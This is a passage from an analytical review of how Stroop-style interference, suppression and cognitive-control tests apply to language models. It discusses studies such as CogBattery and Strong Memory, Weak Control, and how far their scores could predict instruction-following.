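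The labels "automatic" and "controlled" do not fit all of these results. The base models' benefit lasts over long gaps, as expected of an automatic process. But it comes mostly from the earlier answers, and a model that copied its previous answer to "tiger" would show the same pattern. The instruction-tuned models' sensitivity to gaps could come from a learned tendency to avoid repetition, as Ren and Wang acknowledge, and need not involve a goal.

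Repetition also usually supported the correct answer in these tasks. A stronger test of automaticity is whether a process continues when the instruction opposes it. The label reversal came closest to this, because the model first learned to answer A for living things and then had to answer B. In three base models, words seen before the reversal still had an advantage under the new labels, which suggests that some of the benefit was tied to the word rather than the answer.

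Cohen and colleagues discuss an experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar in which people learned colour names for unfamiliar shapes. At first, ink colours interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes did not interfere with naming the inks. By the usual reasoning, colour naming would then be automatic, yet the same skill appears controlled in the Stroop task. After 20 days of practice, the shapes interfered with naming the inks instead. Cohen and colleagues concluded that automaticity is a matter of degree and that interference depends on the relative strength of the two processes. For a language model, measuring prior strength is therefore more useful than labelling a process automatic or controlled. It also lets researchers compare the base and instruction-tuned versions on the same scale.

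### Suppressed concepts that stay active

Instructions can also name the thing they forbid. In experiments that began in 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues found that people told not to think of a white bear may find the thought harder to avoid. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

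They used 17 concepts and 136 requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each request appeared alone, with an instruction to include the concept, with an instruction not to mention it, with a ban on a description of it, and with a ban on something unrelated. To detect the concept inside the model, they trained linear probes. A probe takes the model's internal state h and calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

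where training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for texts about the concept and low for similar texts without it.

The scores were highest when the model had to include the concept, lower when it had to avoid it, and much lower when the prompt did not mention it. In the state at the last token, the ban raised the score by up to 0.278 compared with the plain request, an effect that peaked in layer 3 and then declined. When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged the states over all tokens, the increase reached 0.632 and stayed high through most of the network.

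The averaged result is expected, because the average includes the tokens "white bear". The last token is a better test, where the concept faded in later layers. A ban that only described "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" also raised the scores, so the effect does not depend on the exact words. But a model that understands this description has to represent something like a polar bear, so the probes may be detecting comprehension of the instruction rather than a failed attempt to suppress the concept.

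The effects on the models' writing were small. None of the texts written under a ban named the forbidden concept, compared with 10 percent of those written when the prompt didn't mention it. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded texts that broke the ban from the analysis of internal states, and if they also excluded them when counting mentions, the zero would mean little. Texts written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than those written without one, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. But a model told not to mention self-harm, for example, often wrote about crisis support, which is a sensible way to obey the instruction and would raise the similarity score even if nothing had leaked.

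Ramnauth and Scassellati do not claim to have found the full white bear effect, which would require higher scores after a ban than after an instruction to include the concept. Probes cannot show whether the model uses the information they detect. The model might need an active representation of the concept to avoid it, or the representation might make the forbidden word more likely.

Proverb prompts could help separate these possibilities. One version would say "End the sentence with 'heavy'", a second would add "and not with 'fonder'", and a third would instead add "and not with 'seven'" to control for the longer instruction. If naming "fonder" makes it more likely relative to "heavy", the ban has strengthened the habit. The researcher could then weaken the probe's direction for "fonder" in the model's internal state. If "fonder" became less likely, that would suggest the representation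 contributes to the habit. If it became more likely, that would suggest the representation helps the model obey the ban.

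## What the results say about cognitive control in models

Researchers agree that conflict makes many language models fail, but they draw different conclusions about control. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) conclude from the long lists of coloured words that models lack executive control, another name for cognitive control. Wang and colleagues, who tested 47 vision-language models, believe that control emerges as models get larger. Wang, who ran the glossary experiment, uses the design of the Stroop task without assuming that models process conflict as people do.

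### A missing mechanism

In an interview with Dolan, Patel says transformers have no explicit mechanism for top-down modulation. Such a mechanism would use a goal to prioritize relevant information from the start and to keep inhibiting the habitual response. Patel argues transformer attention "can only impose a soft constraint" on reading, whereas executive control would impose a hard one.

Transformers have no built-in part for holding a goal, whereas the network that Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland built had a unit for each task. This difference in design does not show that transformers cannot resolve conflict, because training might give them another way to hold a goal.

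The performance claim fits the collapse on long lists well. The abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News reports that accuracy remained excellent on matching colours but collapsed on conflicting ones, and attributes this to a failure to increase control as interference rose. The claim fits less well with GPT-4o's 91 percent accuracy on five conflicting words, and with the near-human performance of the largest models in *CogBattery* on a written Stroop task. It also fits less well with Hu's finding that most models did better on a second conflicting word after a first, although that result has other possible explanations.

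The contrast between soft and hard constraints is less decisive than it sounds. An attention head gives the token at position i the weight

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)),

where s is a score for each token. No weight is ever exactly zero, so the constraint is soft in a mathematical sense. But if the relevant token's score is 10 higher than a distracting token's, it receives about 22,000 times as much weight. Human control is not perfectly hard either, since conflicting words still slow people down. If models have weaker control than people, the cause must be how strong or stable the constraint is, and the formula alone does not determine that.

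Patel also calls the Stroop task "diagnostic of a structural constraint", but would regard success after more training as a task-specific skill. This makes the theory difficult to test with Stroop scores alone, because failure would count as evidence of a missing mechanism but success would not count against the theory.

### Control from ordinary training

Wang and colleagues point out that earlier computer models of the Stroop task included parts designed for control. Vision-language models have no such parts, and developers train them mainly to predict text. But larger models show smaller congruency effects on standard tasks, so Wang and colleagues conclude that control may not need a specialised module.

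Some results from other experiments fit this view. In Wang's regression, instruction-tuned models showed 0.74 nats less interference than base models, and larger models also showed less interference. Ordinary training can therefore reduce interference without changing the architecture. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) examines whether standard transformers can learn gating, the selection of what enters and leaves working memory. Its title likens the mechanisms that emerged to circuits between the frontal lobes and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. However, the models were trained on human working-memory tasks, so Patel could call their gating task-specific too.

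The evidence for control is that the congruency effect is smaller in larger models, although this could also come from better vision or a better understanding of the question. The presence of the effect is not evidence of control, because a model with a strong habit and no control would have a very large one.

The benchmark's results also limit the conclusion. Even the largest models did not fully overcome conflict on the harder tasks, whereas people do when given enough time. The preference for reading text over identifying objects persisted across model sizes. Wang and colleagues write that removing this preference will require changes to architecture or training objectives, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that flexible control may emerge "through scaling alone".

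*CogBattery* provides mixed evidence on whether larger models have less Stroop interference. Its nine largest models had much less than the full set, but a regression across the models showed no reliable relationship with size. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70 percent of models were over one human standard deviation from the human average, and larger models were not consistently closer to it. Larger models may be better at many tasks without performing more like people.

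### A method for controlled comparisons

Wang describes the analogy with the Stroop task as "methodological" and notes that a model should keep the ordinary meaning of "doctor" for use outside the glossary. Interference may therefore be a side effect of useful knowledge rather than a sign of a damaged or missing faculty.

This modest position is compatible with almost all the results, including the absence of a relationship between prior strength and interference for antonyms. But it predicts little. It does not explain why accuracy falls so steeply as a list gets longer, or why an earlier conflict should change a later answer.

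Even so, controlled measurements can test ideas about mechanism. Wang mentions a Bayesian interpretation of prompting, in which the prompt supplies evidence that updates the model's prior preference among answers. In its simplest form, for the glossary items,

conflict margin = evidence from the definition − prior strength.

If the definition supplied as much evidence when the model has a habitual answer as it does in the neutral prompt, where the model has no prior preference between the answers, each additional nat of prior strength would add one nat of interference, giving a slope of one. If the definition completely removed the old meaning's influence, the slope would be zero. Wang's overall slope of about 0.1 is much closer to zero, which suggests that the definition weakens the habit as well as outweighing it.

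The slope could also be low for less interesting reasons. A general preference for one answer would affect the conflict and neutral prompts equally, so it would cancel out of the interference score. Random error in measuring prior strength would flatten the slope further. A stronger test would vary the familiar word while keeping both answers the same, then check whether the slope stays low.

### What the human comparison leaves out

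Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Moving From Bilingual Traits to States* warns that researchers can't connect two tasks just by saying that both need "inhibition". They also need a linking hypothesis, a step-by-step account of how each task uses that ability. The warning is about tests on people, but comparing people with models requires the same kind of account for two very different systems.

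Psychologists do not agree on what the Stroop effect measures in people. In the abstract of their published paper, reprinted by Neuroscience News, Patel and colleagues describe the task as "widely regarded as the gold standard" for testing executive control of attention. Algom, Fitousi and Chajut (2022) question that status in *Can the Stroop effect serve as the gold standard of conflict monitoring*. They describe the effect as a key test of selective attention and criticise recent modelling and brain research for ignoring its primary meaning. A person or model could select the wrong information without having a separate problem detecting conflict or increasing control.

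Models also have no established equivalent of the effort that people feel when they resist a habit. A researcher could ask a model how difficult an item was, but its answer might not reflect how it processed the item. In *CogBattery*, models and people answered two-choice questions and rated their confidence. One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means the ratings are uninformative. People scored 0.714 and models 0.573. The probabilities that models assigned to their answers were more informative, scoring 0.763 in the 41 models that met the threshold for this analysis. Confidence is different from effort, but the gap between models' ratings and their probabilities is a reason not to rely on how models describe their confidence or effort.

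Most human memory tasks hide information after showing it, but models can still read it in the prompt. Models in *CogBattery* correctly repeated 75.0 percent of nine-digit lists, compared with 32.7 percent for people. But they correctly reversed only 61.1 percent of three-digit lists, compared with 96.1 percent for people. Over five rounds of learning 16 words, models recalled 13.5 words in the first round and did not improve, while people recalled 7.2 at first and gained about 1.5 per round. Hou and colleagues therefore do not treat the digit scores as measures of memory capacity or the word scores as measures of learning.

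The text visible to a model also affects tests of control. If a model ignores an instruction that is still in its context, it cannot have forgotten the instruction in the ordinary sense, though the failure may look like goal neglect.

Finally, a collection of models is not a sample from a population in the way a group of people can be, because many models are related and researchers choose which versions to include. Adding ten small models to *CogBattery* could change the average without adding any information about the large ones. Resampling whole model families accounts for some of the similarity between related models, but it does not make the collection representative of all possible models.

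### Separating the word from the colour

Text versions of the Stroop task change the stimulus too. *CogBattery* replaces the ink with a label, so the word and the colour are separate pieces of text, whereas in the standard human task they belong to the same object.

Curtis and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in people. Standard trials showed a coloured word, such as "green" in red. Primed trials showed the word in a single neutral colour and then a row of Xs in the colour to name. The Xs appeared 550 milliseconds after the word in the first experiment and 250 milliseconds in the second. Each participant did both kinds of trial in random order.

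The researchers compared the results using delta plots, which show how interference changes from a person's fastest responses to their slowest. To make one, a researcher sorts the response times in each condition, divides them into equal groups and subtracts the neutral time from the incongruent time in each group. The table gives invented results for three of the groups.

| Responses | Interference, standard task | Interference, primed task |
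|---|---|---|
| Fastest fifth | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| Middle fifth | 60 ms | 30 ms |
| Slowest fifth | 120 ms | 30 ms |

With both delays, Curtis and colleagues found that interference in the standard task was large and grew among slower responses, while interference in the primed task was smaller and stayed constant across response speeds. They conclude that the two tasks involve qualitatively different mechanisms and that the primed effect "is not a 'Stroop effect'".

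Earlier experiments support the distinction. *Evidence accumulation in the integrated and primed Stroop tasks* found the same difference in delta plots and reported that interference dominated in the standard task and facilitation in the primed one. *Spatial Integration and the Underlying Mechanisms of Cross-Modality Interference* describes studies that separated word and colour in space, for example by placing the word 1, 5 or 10 centimetres from a colour patch. The effect shrank as the distance increased.

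By this standard, *CogBattery*'s written task is closer to the primed task than to Stroop's original, so comparing its scores with those of people who saw coloured ink may mean comparing different effects. Separating word and colour normally makes the congruency effect smaller in people, so the separation alone cannot explain why the effect was much larger in models. Models may instead have trouble working out which of two colour words to report.

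The image tests by Patel and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Hu are less open to this objection because they keep the word and its colour together. It is uncertain whether a vision-language model represents them as one object. Researchers could test this by moving the word away from a colour patch in steps, as in the human experiments. If interference does not shrink with distance, the model probably does not depend on this kind of integration.

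A delta plot has no direct equivalent for a model's one-word answer, because the model's response time does not vary with conflict. Sorting items by log-probability margin would show whether interference is larger on harder items, but not how a decision develops over time.

### High memory scores and weaker control

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* combines several memory tasks with one test of attentional control and one of flexibility. Its main experiments use six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters: a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The researchers wrote 30 versions of the prompts to reduce the influence of any one wording. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, along with approximate human scores.

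| Task | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Flanker task, incongruent trials | about 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Task | 12–32% | 77% |

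The models' memory advantage is large when they can copy visible information, but much less certain when they have to update or rearrange it. All six models scored below people on the 2-back task. The title's contrast between memory and control is therefore partly a contrast between retrieving text and manipulating it.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. After each choice, the participant learns whether it was correct, and the rule changes without warning. The models sorted 102 cards, with each rule lasting for 10 to 15 turns. A model that chose one of the three rules at random would get about 33 percent right, so the scores in the table are no better than guessing. Explaining a strategy in the prompt helped some models, and the best result was 52 percent.

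With the basic prompt, most of the models apparently failed to learn the current rule, so they had little to override when it changed. The models followed the previous rule on only 2 to 9 percent of cards and made other errors on 60 to 81 percent, while people followed the previous rule on 12 percent and made other errors on 9 percent. The models' errors are therefore not evidence that the previous rule was hard to override.

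The same team got different results in an earlier report, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025). When they gave the same six models a similar 102-card task, the models followed the previous rule on 31 to 50 percent of cards. The prompts differed, and the researchers may also have classified errors differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the card-sorting results are weak evidence about whether models persist with old rules.

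Another possible explanation for the flanker results is that models may have difficulty with the idea of a centre, as de Langis and colleagues note. Congruent rows do not reveal this difficulty, because every letter calls for the same response. Neutral rows, in which the surrounding letters have no assigned response, would help separate it from interference.

Reasoning greatly improved flanker performance. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek R1, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off and on.

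| Model | Congruent | Incongruent | Congruency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 47.1% | 47.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | 97.7% | 91.0% | 6.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 91.7% | 63.8% | 27.9 points |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% | 0.9 points |

These gains are hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle conflict. However, the models often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens for a task that takes people less than half a second. Their answers were equally long on congruent and incongruent trials, so reasoning length did not increase with conflict as response time does in people. One model's reasoning also included the possibility that "middle letter" meant the third letter, which supports the suspicion that some errors came from trouble finding the centre.

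Reasoning helped less with card sorting. The reasoning version of Llama scored between 14 and 30 percent, depending on the prompt, while the ordinary version scored between 28 and 33 percent. Qwen3-8B reached 53 percent with one prompt, but its comparison model was the older Qwen2-7B, so the improvement may not come from reasoning. Some answers reached the 30,000-token limit before finishing.

More recent models do much better on a version of this task. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with each model's earlier choices included in the prompt. Completing a rule required five consecutive correct answers, and the score was five divided by the total number of guesses, so a model that took eight guesses would score 0.625. Eleven people averaged 0.782 without a written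 history of their choices and 0.838 with one, and the best models matched or exceeded the human range on text versions. The low scores in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* therefore do not show a permanent weakness in language models.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* also reports that memory capacity did not show a human-like correlation with the other abilities. Six models are too few to test this well, because a correlation in a sample that small must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The experiment would usually miss the moderate correlations found in people. The reported correlation of 0.82 between model size and memory only just passes this threshold.

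### Is control one ability?

When people who do well on one control task also tend to do well on another, psychologists often take this as evidence that both tasks draw on the same ability. Hou and colleagues applied this logic to *CogBattery*'s 13 tasks, which they divided by origin into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. The cognitive control group contained the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks.

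A correlation between two tasks can arise simply because some models are better at everything. Hou and colleagues therefore asked whether the groups improved predictions beyond a model's general performance. They left out one model family at a time and used the others to build two predictions for each task. The simpler prediction used the main dimension of variation in the other 12 tasks. The second added the average score on tasks from the same psychological group, after removing what general performance already explained. The benefit of the groups was

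gain = 1 − (prediction error with groups / prediction error without groups).

The error fell by about 3 percent, from 1.563 to 1.515, but the 95 percent interval for the improvement ran from −5.9 to 6.0 percent. Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. About 15 percent of these groupings predicted at least as well as the psychological one, so the psychological labels gave no reliable advantage over random grouping.

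Model size mattered more, since the main dimension accounted for 39 percent of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Digit span and Stroop scores correlated at 0.44 in models but 0.06 in a group of people. A model's Stroop score may therefore reflect broad capability that also helps it repeat digits.

The scores for this analysis measured more than control. For the Stroop task, Hou and colleagues averaged accuracy on congruent and incongruent trials, which mixes the ability to resist the word with the ability to identify the colour label. When they used 12 task-specific measures instead, many of them differences between conditions, the groups still gave no reliable gain. But difference scores can be unreliable, so this second result is not conclusive.

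Hou and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect groups as distinct as those in people. They simulated 100 sets of scores with groups about that distinct. In 97 sets, no more than 5 percent of random groupings did as well as the true one, so this comparison usually detected the groups. The interval for the gain excluded zero in only 26 sets, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence against real groups.

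A direct comparison with people was inconclusive. Among 345 people who did five of the tasks, the average correlation within groups was 0.158 higher than the average between groups. In models it was 0.022 lower. The difference between people and models was 0.180, with an interval from −0.102 to 0.371, so it could be zero. *CogBattery* gives researchers a reason to report Stroop, flanker and go/no-go results separately instead of averaging them into a control score, but it does not establish that models lack control or that its tasks have nothing in common.

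### Predicting ordinary instruction-following

There appears to be no direct evidence that Stroop-type scores predict how well models follow instructions in ordinary use. *CogBattery* and *Strong Memory, Weak Control* do not test this, and Wang and colleagues leave tests in natural settings to future work. Patel suggests in the interview with Dolan that executive control is essential for staying on task in long interactions. But Patel also says few tasks share the Stroop task's competition between a strongly activated response and an instructed one, which makes it less certain that the scores predict instruction following in general.

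Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on their cognitive tests correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks of general capability. The cognitive tests do not include a Stroop task, and general capability is not the same as following instructions. The correlation could also arise because larger or newer models do better on both kinds of test.

A partial correlation can remove the part of a relationship associated with size. For Stroop scores x, instruction-following scores y and model size z, it is

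(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

Suppose Stroop and instruction-following scores correlate at 0.5, and their correlations with model size are 0.6 and 0.8, respectively. The partial correlation between the scores, controlling for size, is then only 0.02/0.48, or about 0.04, so Stroop scores would add almost nothing to a prediction of instruction-following based on size.

A useful study would include many model families and measure outcomes on real tasks, such as whether a coding agent follows rules that oppose its usual behaviour. It would also measure how often models follow equally difficult rules that agree with their usual behaviour. The Stroop score should predict the difference between the two rates, because a score that predicts both equally well may reflect only general ability.

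Prior strength may be more useful than a model's overall Stroop score for predicting when the model will break an instruction. A developer could measure how often a model adds comments to code unasked, then test whether this rate predicts violations of a rule against comments. Wang cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which stronger priors in a base model predicted failures under conflict after a rapid adaptation method was applied. This supports the idea only indirectly, but the same approach could be tried with instructions that people actually give.
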